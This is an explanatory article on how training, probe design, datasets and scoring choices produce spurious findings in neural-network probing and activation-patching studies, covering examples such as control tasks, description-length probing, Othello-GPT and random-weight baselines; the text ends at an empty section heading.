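# How training and evaluation choices produce spurious findings in neural-network probing and intervention studies

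## What makes an interpretability finding spurious?

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and passes on another. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, determines the rules for these steps by adjusting millions or billions of weights until the network produces the right outputs. Anyone can read every number in the trained network, but almost none has an obvious meaning. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers mean. Two common methods are probing, in which a researcher trains a small classifier to predict some property from the network's internal numbers, and intervention, in which the researcher changes those numbers and observes the effect on the output.

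Probing and intervention studies can both produce spurious findings, which look convincing but come from how the researcher set up the study rather than how the network computes.

### The tools

English verbs agree with their subjects in number, as in "the author is" and "the authors are". In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", a network that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "teachers", would wrongly choose "are". Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, call such nouns attractors. Much of the work on agreement uses BERT, a 2018 language model from Google trained to fill in blanked-out words. Researchers blank out the verb and check whether BERT gives "is" or "are" the higher probability.

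For each word position, every layer of BERT computes a vector of 768 numbers, called the *internal state* at that layer and position. This vector is a point in a 768-dimensional space. A single direction in that space, or a *subspace* made up of several directions, may carry one piece of information while the rest of the space carries others.

A *probe* is a small model trained to predict a property from a network's internal states while the network stays frozen. To probe for grammatical number, a researcher runs BERT on a few thousand sentences, stores the state at each subject noun, labels it singular or plural, and fits a classifier. A linear probe multiplies each of the state's 768 values by a weight, adds up the products and turns the total into a probability. With probes of this kind, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, removed nearly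 all uncertainty about the number of visible nouns and verbs at every layer of BERT. Researchers often restrict probes to simple functions because, as *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) explains, the exercise would otherwise be trivial.

A probe reads a network's state without changing it, so it can't show whether later layers use that state. To test this, a researcher has to change the state, and a standard method is the *interchange intervention*, also known as activation patching. The researcher first runs the network on a *source* input, such as "The authors that the teachers admire ___ happy", and stores the state at "authors" in some layer. The researcher then runs the network on the *base* input, which has "author" in the singular, and replaces the state at "author" in the same layer with the stored one before the remaining layers run. If BERT's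 more probable verb changes from "is" to "are", the swap caused the change. Copying the whole state (*whole-state patching*) transfers everything in it, so a researcher who wants to attribute the effect to number has to find a number subspace and copy only the part of the state that lies in it.

*Causal abstraction* compares the network with an algorithm simple enough to write down. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain it with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesized algorithm adds the first two, stores the sum, and then adds the third. On 1, 2, 3 it gives 6. Replacing its stored sum with the one from 4, 5, 6, which is 9, changes its output to 9 + 3 = 12. The matching intervention on the network takes the activations at the place where the sum supposedly sits and replaces them with those from its run on 4, 5, 6. If the network also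 outputs 12, it matches the algorithm in this case. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if they match for every pair of inputs and every intermediate variable. For subject-verb agreement, the algorithm would have one intermediate variable, the number of the subject, and a rule that turns singular into "is" and plural into "are". An *alignment map* states which part of the network's internal state corresponds to which variable.

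Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts. If base and source are always the same input, IIA is just ordinary accuracy, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*. IIA therefore adds information beyond ordinary accuracy only when the base and source inputs differ.

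Early studies looked for the alignment map by testing groups of neurons one after another. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns the map instead. DAS rotates the internal state into new coordinates, swaps some of those coordinates between source and base, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts only the rotation, to make the outputs agree with the algorithm's predictions as often as possible. Because IIA measures this agreement, DAS trains its map to increase IIA.

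### Three claims

Suppose a probe predicts almost perfectly, from a middle layer of BERT, whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. A reader might conclude that this information *can be decoded* from the layer's activations, that BERT *uses* the information in that layer, or that BERT *computes by* the subject-verb agreement rule. These claims need different evidence.

To show that a property is decodable, it is enough for a probe to predict it accurately on fresh examples, provided the probe beats what it would score without information from the network. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the example of a chatbot that refuses some requests. If a probe predicts refusal from one of the model's layers, we can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal there,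 still less that the layer computes it.

Showing that a model uses the information a probe decodes requires an intervention. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) fitted a series of linear probes for subject number, removing each probe's direction before fitting the next, until they had an eight-dimensional number subspace. They then pushed BERT's states to the opposite side of that subspace. If this only erased number, BERT should be right about half the time, but if it made BERT read the opposite number, BERT should nearly always be wrong. When they applied the push at every word position in layer 8, BERT went from 91.7% correct to 84.6% incorrect, which is very clear evidence that it uses the encoded number. Often, though, a probe can decode information that the model doesn't use, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues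 (2026) found for a truthfulness probe in *Decodability is Not Causality*.

Even an intervention can mislead about whether a model uses a property. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) distinguishes incomplete interventions, which leave some of the target information intact, from unselective ones, which also damage correlated properties. Incomplete interventions tend to understate the model's use of the property, and unselective ones tend to overstate it. Hao and Linzen checked for unintended damage by shifting the hidden states of words that have no grammatical number. BERT's predictions for those words did not get worse, but the same shift along eight random dimensions raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a factor of 52.8.

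Showing that a network implements a particular algorithm takes the most evidence. The network must respond as the algorithm predicts when a researcher swaps the values of each of its variables, and rival algorithms must predict the responses less well. High interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for one candidate is not enough. In the distributed alignment search (DAS) paper, Geiger and colleagues studied a BERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a subspace with an IIA of 100% for a variable meaning "the first word entails the second". They then fitted another rotation inside that subspace, which split it almost perfectly, with an IIA of up to 98%, into parts that held the identities of the two words. Copying both identities also copies the relation between the words, so the swaps had worked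 without the subspace storing whether one word entails the other.

### A toy network

A network with two hidden numbers is enough to produce most of these confusions. Let x1 be the number of the subject and x2 the number of the noun nearest the verb, with 0 for singular and 1 for plural. The hidden state simply copies them: h1 = x1 and h2 = x2. The output is h1, where 0 means "is" and 1 means "are". So the network conjugates correctly every time and ignores the nearer noun. In the data, as in much ordinary text, the two nouns mostly agree:

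| Subject (x1) | Nearer noun (x2) | Sentences | Hidden state (h1, h2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular | singular | 450 | (0, 0) | is |
| plural | plural | 450 | (1, 1) | are |
| singular | plural | 50 | (0, 1) | is |
| plural | singular | 50 | (1, 0) | are |

A probe on the full state puts all its weight on h2 and decodes the nearer noun correctly in all 1,000 sentences. But replacing h2 with its value from any other sentence never changes the model's output, so the model does not use the property that the probe decodes.

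A probe given only h1 has no access to the nearer noun, but it can predict that the nearer noun matches the subject, which is correct for 900 of the 1,000 sentences. Blind guessing would be correct for 500. A researcher who saw 90% accuracy against a 50% baseline could easily report that h1 encodes the nearer noun. All 100 errors occur in sentences where the nouns differ, and the same probe's accuracy drops to 50% on a test set where they differ half the time.

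Interventions on the same data have the same problem. Suppose a researcher tests a false algorithm, "conjugate the verb to match the nearer noun", by aligning its one variable with h1. The researcher draws base and source sentences at random and replaces h1 in the base with its value from the source. The network then outputs the number of the source's subject, while the algorithm predicts the number of the source's nearer noun. These agree 90% of the time, so the false algorithm has an IIA of 90%. The true algorithm has an IIA of 100%, but a researcher who never tested it would not have that score for comparison. If the researcher had aligned the false algorithm with h2, which does encode the nearer noun, IIA would have been 50%, because the output would still have matched the base's subject.

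Geiger and colleagues published a similar construction in 2021. Their network has three hidden units, which hold i + j, i + j + k and k. Probes read i + j and k perfectly from the first and third units, but only the second affects the output.

### Where a study's choices enter

The network's training comes first, because it determines what a state contains, including information that no later layer uses, like h2 in the toy. Training can also create the structure that the researcher later looks for. In their main experiment, Geiger and colleagues found that BERT, trained to judge inferences between sentences full of words like "every" and "no", partly works out the relation between phrases step by step, as a logician's algorithm would. But their training data included separate labelled examples for the intermediate phrases, and without those BERT's test accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.5%. The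 result may well be true of the network they trained, but it is much weaker evidence of what BERT would have learned from whole sentences alone. Hao and Linzen addressed a narrower worry, that their finding depended on one lucky training run. They repeated the experiment on 25 BERT models with different starting weights and got similar results.

Researchers training a probe or alignment map must choose how flexible it is, which layer and word position supply its examples, and how many dimensions it can use. If the map is flexible enough, they can fit it even to a network that has learned nothing. Geiger and colleagues saw interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) rise on a randomly initialised network once its hidden layer was large enough.

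The dataset determines which explanations a study can distinguish. The toy study could barely distinguish the subject from the nearer noun when the two agreed in number in 90% of sentences, and could not do so at all when they always agreed. Real sentences contain similar overlaps that are easy to miss. In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" also indicates that the subject is singular. Hao and Linzen found that shifting the hidden state at the subject alone had no effect in sentences with such a second cue. In sentences without one, the same intervention in layers 0 to 6 brought accuracy close to zero. Two researchers using different sentence templates could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the same position in the same model.

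Finally, a finding can be spurious because of how it is scored, which includes the choice of metric, baseline, and which of several runs to report. In the toy example, a score of 90% looks impressive compared with the 50% expected from guessing, but poor compared with the 100% that the correct algorithm achieves. The DAS paper reports the best IIA of three runs, measured on the same data used to train the rotation, and both choices tend to raise the score. Selective reporting is common enough that *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists cherry-picked examples and missing baselines among the field's standing problems.

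### Errors in both directions

A spurious finding is an apparent result about a network's internals that comes from the study's choices rather than from how the network computes. This definition is wider than some in the literature. Lasri and colleagues, for instance, call an *encoding* spurious if a probe can extract a property from it but the model may not use that property. They contrast this with a functional encoding, which the model does use. Their definition covers h2 in the toy example, but it excludes the false algorithm with its IIA of 90% and every case in which a study misses something real.

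A finding can also be spurious when it describes the data correctly. h1 does predict the nearer noun in 90% of the toy sentences, and anyone who repeats the measurement on those sentences will get the same number. The mistake is in the inference from that number to a claim about the network. Replicating the result on the same data, with the same kind of probe and the same score, therefore doesn't protect against this mistake.

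Spurious findings include false negatives, in which a study misses structure that the network has. The DAS paper gives a small example. A network receives two truth values, coded 1 and 0, and outputs "true" only if both are true. Its hidden state is the input pair rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8. The obvious algorithm keeps the two truth values as separate variables and combines them at the end. In one test of whether the network implements this algorithm, the base input is (false, true), with hidden state (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input is (true, true), with hidden state (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the algorithm's first variable with its source value gives "true". Replacing h1 with its source value gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network outputs "false", which seems to refute the algorithm. But rotating the hidden state back by 20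 degrees recovers the two inputs as separate coordinates. Replacing the first of those with its source value makes h1 + h2 equal 1.88, so the network outputs "true", as the algorithm predicts. The first test failed only because it treated individual neurons as the natural units. Geiger and colleagues themselves call the negative conclusion "spurious".

The same thing happened in BERT, a full-sized model. Hao and Linzen first defined a subspace for grammatical number using probes trained on states at the subject's position. Pushing number to the opposite side in that subspace had no effect in layers 10 to 12, at any position, which would suggest that the top layers don't use a linear encoding of number. But when they trained the probes on states at the verb's position instead, the push at layer 12 cut accuracy to 7.6%.

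Negative results are also harder to establish. Low probe accuracy may mean that the probe was too simple, and Barez and colleagues warn against concluding from it that a property is missing. Unchanged behaviour after an erasure does not show that the model had no use for the erased information, since the model may have relied on a second copy elsewhere. Hao and Linzen say that their own method can show that BERT uses a linear encoding of some feature but can never prove that BERT does not.

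## Does a probe read the representation or learn the task itself?

A probe is itself a trained model, so part of its score may come from what it learned in its own training rather than from what the network computed. In part-of-speech tagging, for example, the task is to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on, and most English words take the same label nearly every time they occur. A probe that can identify the current word from an internal state could memorise a label for every word in the vocabulary, such as noun for "teacher" and verb for "admires". It would then score well on new sentences even if the network had no representation of parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if a state preserves everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from it.

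### Control tasks

To address this, Hewitt and Liang trained the same kind of probe on a *control task*, a second task that it could solve only by memorising. They used the Penn Treebank, a collection of English sentences annotated with 45 part-of-speech tags. For each distinct word, they drew one tag at random, with common tags more likely, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. If "dog" drew the adverb tag, it was labelled an adverb in every sentence. These labels are unrelated to grammar but consistent, so a probe that can identify a word and has memorised its tag will also label it correctly in new sentences. The probe has to guess only for words that were missing from its training data.

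The probe's *selectivity* is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They did the same for dependency edge prediction, a harder task in which the probe must find each word's grammatical parent in the sentence. The answer is a position rather than a tag, so they randomly assigned each distinct word one of three rules: always choose the word itself, the first word of the sentence, or the last.

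The network was ELMo, a 2018 language model with two layers that compute a vector for each word from its context. Some of the probes on its first layer were linear, or bilinear (the equivalent for pairs of words). The others were multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), small neural networks with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units. All figures are percentages.

| Probe | Tagging | Control | Selectivity | Dependency edges | Control | Selectivity |
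|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear / bilinear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| MLP, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| MLP, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

On real tags, the accuracies of the linear probe and the MLPs differ by 0.1 points. But the MLPs can also learn random tags with about 93% accuracy, so their 97.3% on real tags is weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. The linear probe's result is open to the same doubt, since it got 71.2% of the random tags right. On dependency edges, the MLP with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random rules than on English syntax. These results show that the MLPs could have memorised the real tasks, but don't prove that they did. Barez and colleagues also interpret low selectivity as a sign that we can't tell whether a probe memorised the task.

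Researchers at the time usually constrained their probes with dropout, which switches off random units during training. Dropout barely improved selectivity here, and it lowered the two-layer MLP's selectivity on tagging from 4.2 to 3.4. Shrinking the probe did help. When the one-layer MLP had 10 hidden units instead of 1,000, its selectivity rose to 16.6 and it still tagged 97.2% of words correctly. Hewitt and Liang concluded that probes with hundreds of hidden units were far larger than tagging required. For dependency edges, though, the two-layer MLP remained more accurate than the bilinear probe (92.8% against 91.0%) even after Hewitt and Liang had tuned both for selectivity, so a researcher who uses only the most selective probe may miss some syntax.

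Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Several earlier studies found that probes tag parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to recognise from the first layer, which is closer to the input, and that probes rely on this. If so, the first layer's higher accuracy would not mean that it represents parts of speech better.

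### The case for the biggest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, thought this whole approach was mistaken. They start from a definition. If T is the tag and R the network's state, the amount that the state tells us about the tag is their mutual information,

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before we see the state, and H(T | R) is what remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term directly. But a probe's average error in bits (its cross-entropy) is never smaller than H(T | R), so subtracting it from H(T) gives a lower bound on the information. The better the probe, the tighter the bound. A deliberately weak probe just gives a worse estimate, so researchers should use the best probe they can train, however large. On this view Hewitt and Liang's question poses a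 false choice, because a probe can learn a task from a representation only if the representation contains the information.

Then comes a theorem that makes trouble for everyone. No computation can add information about the tag to what the sentence already contains, so BERT's states can't contain more than the sentence does. They don't contain less either. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same states, so in principle one could recover the sentence from them. Writing S for the sentence, the argument is

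I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; BERT⁻¹(BERT(S))) = I(T; S)

and all these quantities must be equal. Nothing in the proof depends on what BERT has learned. A perfect probe would therefore reveal how much a sentence determines its tags, which is a fact about English and not about BERT.

The theorem seems right, given its mild assumption that states are unique, but I(T; R) then seems to be the wrong thing to measure. A photo's raw pixels contain all the information about whether it shows a cat, yet nobody would say that the pixels represent cats. A network can, however, make information easier to use. Pimentel and colleagues accept this. They say that probing might sensibly measure *ease of extraction*, and that the field should define this rigorously instead of counting a probe's layers.

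Their own experiments support the same conclusion. They trained large probes on a multilingual version of BERT in eleven languages and compared them with probes on fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. In English, the uncertainty about a tag was 3.61 bits. BERT's states left 0.23 bits of it and fastText's vectors left 0.39, so BERT's gain over fastText was 4.4% of the total. In six of the eleven languages the gain was negative, down to −4.2% in Turkish. Their theory rules out a negative gain, because BERT's states determine which word they belong to, and therefore its fastText vector. They attribute the negative results to the difficulty of learning the required functions from limited data. So even though they used the best of 50 probes for each estimate, they measured what a probe could extract in practice, not how much information was there.

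Pimentel and colleagues' objections to control tasks are stronger. A control task always gives a word the same label, even a word like "love" that can be a noun or a verb. This removes the ambiguity that makes tagging a linguistic problem, and the ideal solver becomes a lookup table with no learned parameters. Choosing probes for selectivity also favours probes that are bad at memorising, and Pimentel and colleagues question why that is desirable, since memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. They also dispute one of Hewitt and Liang's examples, in which the MLP probe often tagged names like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural, perhaps because it combined separate cues for plurals and for names, which a linear probe is less able to do. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP made fewer errors overall, so switching to the linear probe would mean misreading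 the network more often.

The mutual information I(T; R) can't distinguish a layer that has organised its information from one that has only passed it on. Selectivity is meant to distinguish them, but it is crude because it penalises all memorising by the probe.

### Counting the cost of the probe

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposed measuring both a probe's accuracy and the effort needed to reach it. Suppose Alice and Bob have the same set of internal states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If both have the same trained probe, sending a label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is about 0.015 bits when the probe gives the correct label a probability of 99% and 6.6 bits when it gives it 1%. But Bob doesn't have the trained probe, so the total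 number of bits must also account for the probe.

One solution, the *online code*, builds the probe up as the message goes along. Alice sends a small first block of labels without compression. Both then train identical probes on that block, and Alice uses hers to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far, and continue with larger and larger blocks until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

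L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels in block i+1 | states in block i+1)

where K is the number of possible labels, t₁ is the size of the first block, θᵢ is the probe trained on the first i blocks, and the sum runs over every block after the first. A probe that catches on after a few hundred examples produces a short message. One that has to memorise each word separately produces a long one, even if it ends up just as accurate.

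The alternative, the *variational code*, sends the probe's weights explicitly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E_β [Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

Here α is a distribution over possible weights that Alice and Bob agree on in advance, and β is the distribution after training. The first term is the code length needed to describe the probe, and the second is the expected code length of the labels yᵢ given the states xᵢ. Training also prunes units that would add more to the first term than they take off the second, so the researcher can see how large a probe the task required.

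Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment with a two-layer MLP. Layer 0 is ELMo's input layer, where a word's vector doesn't depend on its context.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, control | Variational code, real tags | Variational code, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 kilobits | 267 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 kilobits | 470 kilobits |
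| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 kilobits | 612 kilobits |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took far more bits to encode. After pruning, the probe's two hidden layers had 33 and 49 units for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random ones. Description length was also less sensitive than accuracy to the researcher's choices. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on layer 0. Eight of them were more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the random tags never had the shorter description length. With accuracy, even changing the random seed could change whether layer 1 or layer 2 scored higher.

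ELMo's first layer ranks higher than its second by description length, because its code is shorter (85 kilobits against 103). This ranking agrees with the accuracies but disagrees with Hewitt and Liang's selectivities, because those subtract the control score. Subtracting the part-of-speech code length from the control code length would also put the second layer ahead (509 kilobits against 385). Both subtractions give the second layer credit for making words harder to recognise. Whether that credit is appropriate depends on the question, but the plain code length is the better guide to where part of speech is easiest to extract.

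Measuring description length still leaves some choices to the researcher. Alice and Bob have to agree on a kind of probe and a way of training it, and a task that is easy for their probe may not be easy for the network's next layer. Barez and colleagues nevertheless recommend considering description length, along with simple probes. The alignment maps used in causal abstraction involve the same trade-off between flexibility and meaning.

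### Who solves the control task?

Hewitt and Liang's argument assumes that only the probe can learn a control task, because no language model could know the random tags. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) found evidence against this assumption, apparently by accident. To avoid using a separate classifier, they gave GPT-2 the tagging question as text and trained only a prefix of 200 artificial tokens that steers the frozen model towards outputting a tag.

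The prefix reached 94.28% on real tags, slightly better than an MLP probe (94.01%) and clearly better than a linear one (89.56%). On the control task it reached 74.48%, against 69.58% for the MLP and 48.75% for the linear probe. Its selectivity was therefore the lowest of the three, 19.80, which would make it the worst probe by that measure. By a second test, however, the prefix learned the least on its own. With GPT-2's weights reset to random values, it reached only 13.14% on real tags, barely more than always guessing the most common tag, while the MLP still reached 47.89%.

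To resolve the contradiction, they also ran the control task on the randomised GPT-2. Control accuracy fell from 74.48% to 7.66% for the prefix, from 69.58% to 45.71% for the MLP, and from 48.75% to 35.76% for the linear probe. Control accuracy therefore depends on the network as well as the probe.

This is a good objection to treating selectivity as a property of the probe. Training has to supply the arbitrary link between a word and its random tag, but the network has to supply a state from which the probe can recognise the word. Results from the ELMo layers had already suggested this. Prompting isn't necessarily the cleaner method, though. A trained prefix works through the network's own layers, and Li and her coauthors suggest that the noise in a randomised network may simply stop the prefix from learning. If so, we can infer little from its failure there about how much it can learn on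 a working network.

### Controls in recent studies

ELMo and GPT-2 are old models now, and their scores matter mainly for what they showed about probes. The control task is still recommended, and Barez and colleagues list it first among their standards for probing studies. Their other standards include using the least expressive probe that will do, looking at trends across layers and not just the peak, and repeating the work with different seeds and data splits.

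Some recent studies follow the original method closely. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports clearly lower accuracy on control tasks than on all five of its real tasks. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports selectivity at each layer for models such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5. For linear probes on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, selectivity for German inflection (the grammatical form of a word) rises from 0.286 at the input to 0.597 at the last layer. Selectivity for the lexeme (the dictionary word that a form belongs to) never exceeds 0.113. That low figure is hard to interpret and illustrates Pimentel and colleagues' complaint. Recognising a dictionary word is close to memorising a label for each word, so a good lexeme probe should also do well on the control task.

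Other studies use a weaker control under a similar name. They shuffle the labels across individual examples instead of giving each word a fixed random label. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) did this for a three-way classification on 13 models, and average accuracy dropped to 0.332, almost exactly chance, compared with 0.69 to 0.91 with the real labels. But nothing links a shuffled label in the training data to one in the test data, so any probe will score at chance, no matter how much it can memorise. Shuffling can therefore expose a leak between training and test data or a mistake in the scoring, but it can't show that the probe is too powerful. *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, assigned a fixed random answer to each question and took a selectivity above 25% as evidence that its result didn't come from the type of probe. That control has the same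 weakness unless the same questions appear in both training and test data.

A good control preserves any shortcut the probe might use and randomises the rest. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether copying a state from a model's written-out reasoning into another run will lead to the right answer. Copying succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by identifying a state's position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. Each position keeps its success rate, so a probe that beats this control must be distinguishing between states at the same position. *Refit the Probe* (2026) similarly shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs, and its control probes stayed at the accuracy that position alone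 would give.

Besides shuffling labels, *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains a classifier on short character strings from the input text, without using the network, to see how well the wording alone predicts the labels.

An experiment can also be designed so that a probe cannot succeed by memorising. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, trained linear probes to predict how often a letter occurs in a word. They skipped control tasks because no word appeared in both the training and the test data. This split rules out a lookup table, but a probe could still learn a general rule for working out the count from other information in the state. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) fits no classifier. It takes the difference between the average states of two contrasting sets of prompts and applies that direction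 to separate test data. Because the probe's capacity is then no longer the main concern, the study compares its results with those from random directions as well as random labels.

### When the labels hide the structure

All these controls guard against scores that are too high. A probe can also fail on information that the network represents in a fairly simple form, as happened with a network that plays the board game Othello.

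In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and a move flips any opposing discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict legal moves from only the earlier moves. After training on 20 million random games, its top choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time. They then probed its internal states for the board position, labelling each square as black, white or empty. The error rate of linear probes never fell below 20.4%, not much better than on a randomised network, while probes with one hidden layer got it down to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that if the network had a representation of the board, it didn't have a simple linear form.

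Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same trained network and changed the labels. Instead of black and white, they labelled each disc as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. These are the lowest error rates that each team found in any layer:

| Probe and labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
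|---|---|---|
| Linear; black, white, empty | 20.4% | 25.0% |
| One hidden layer; black, white, empty | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| Linear; mine, yours, empty | not tested | 0.4% |

A linear probe with the new labels beat the more complex probe with the old ones. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports nearly the same figures, with accuracy rising from 90.8% in the first layer to 99.5% in the last. The relabelling makes sense for this network because the rules for a legal move are the same for both players and depend only on which discs belong to the player moving and which belong to the opponent.

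Simple arithmetic shows why a linear probe failed on the old labels. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let b be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The disc is black when m × b is +1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum, um + vb + c, and call the disc black if the result is positive. The two black cases require u + v + c and −u − v + c to be positive, and adding them gives c > 0. The two white cases require u − v + c and −u + v + c to be negative, which gives c < 0. No weights satisfy both, even if the state contains m and b perfectly. A hidden layer lets the probe multiply m and b, so the successful nonlinear probes were probably computing part of the disc's color themselves.

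Neither school of thought about probe size would have prevented the mistake. A researcher who trusted only linear probes would have concluded that the network barely tracks the board, and one who used the most accurate probe available would have found the information but misdescribed its form.

Probe accuracy alone doesn't show that the network itself uses "mine" and "yours", so Nanda and colleagues also shifted the network's states along the probe's direction to turn one player's disc into the other's. They then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 test cases, the predictions contained 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.723 without the shift. The more elaborate edits based on the nonlinear probe averaged 0.12 errors.

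A large gap between linear and nonlinear probes on the same labels is therefore a reason to try other labels before calling a representation nonlinear. *Refit the Probe* checks for such a gap. Adding a hidden layer to its linear probe raised the score only from 0.961 to 0.969 in one case and lowered it from 0.560 to 0.525 in another, so the low scores in that study were not a side effect of using linear probes.

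## Why do these methods find structure in untrained networks?

A control task keeps the network and randomises the labels. Researchers can also keep the real labels and give the network random weights. Analyses often find structure in such a network even though it has learned nothing.

### The dead salmon

The best-known demonstration of this kind comes from brain imaging. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2010), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. A scan divides the head into about 130,000 small cubes (voxels), and the usual analysis runs a separate statistical test on each. At a threshold of p < 0.001, that many independent tests would produce about 130 false positives by chance. The analysis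 found a cluster of voxels that appeared active in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column. Both clusters disappeared under either of two standard corrections for the number of tests, even when Bennett and colleagues relaxed the corrected threshold from 5% to 25%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) runs similar analyses on a BERT model with random weights. It uses 300 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative, and averages the model's states over all the words in a sentence. The first analysis splits each layer's averages into principal components, the directions along which they vary most, and checks whether each component correlates with the label. Without a correction, several correlate with it at p < 0.05. The second analysis trains a simple probe on each layer, and the probe predicts the sentiment of held-out sentences better than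 chance.

The paper calls this an easy case because a correction for multiple comparisons removes it. The correction does remove the correlations, which are individually weak and come from running many tests, as with the salmon's voxels. It doesn't remove the probe's result. Unlike the salmon's brain, which held no information about the photographs, the random BERT's states hold information about the reviews they were computed from. More data would only make it clearer that the probe beats chance. The mistake is to conclude that BERT has learned something about sentiment.

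### Testing against random networks

The paper's remedy is to stop comparing probes with guessing and compare them with probes on random networks. The researcher trains a probe on the real network and records its score, T_obs. Then the researcher re-initialises the network's weights B times, trains a new probe each time, and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks scoring at least T_obs) / (B + 1)

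With B = 100, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. The paper applies this test to three probing tasks, two on BERT and one on Pythia-160m, a small open language model. Z is the number of standard deviations by which a score exceeds the baseline.

| Probed property | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (BERT) | All layers better, with large effects | No layer distinguishable |
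| Part of speech (BERT) | Better than always choosing the commonest tag | Only middle layers better, with much smaller effects |
| Latitude and longitude of named places (Pythia) | Z ≈ 100 at the embeddings | Z ≈ 25 at the final layers |

The two Z values come from different layers, so they don't show a single effect shrinking to a quarter of its size. Pythia's embeddings, the vectors it looks up for each word before its first layer, give an R² of about 0.45 on their own. (R² is the share of the variation in a quantity that the predictions account for.) The random networks in this task kept Pythia's trained embeddings but had random weights everywhere else, and their R² fell to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did only slightly better than the embeddings, so most of what looked like a map of the world inside the network was already in the embeddings.

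The sentiment result doesn't show that BERT lacks a representation of sentiment, because a linear probe on averaged states from 1,000 sentences is a narrow test, and BERT's advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers. The paper similarly cautions that layers that fail the part-of-speech test still contain part-of-speech information, though random layers would contain it too.

A random network can still pass a test against fully random weights up to one time in twenty at a 5% threshold, so the paper slightly overstates its case when it also says that by design no dead salmon can survive such a test. Testing each of BERT's 12 layers separately, without correcting for multiple comparisons, raises the chance of at least one false positive. The original salmon study showed the same problem in brain imaging.

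### How random weights preserve and transform the input

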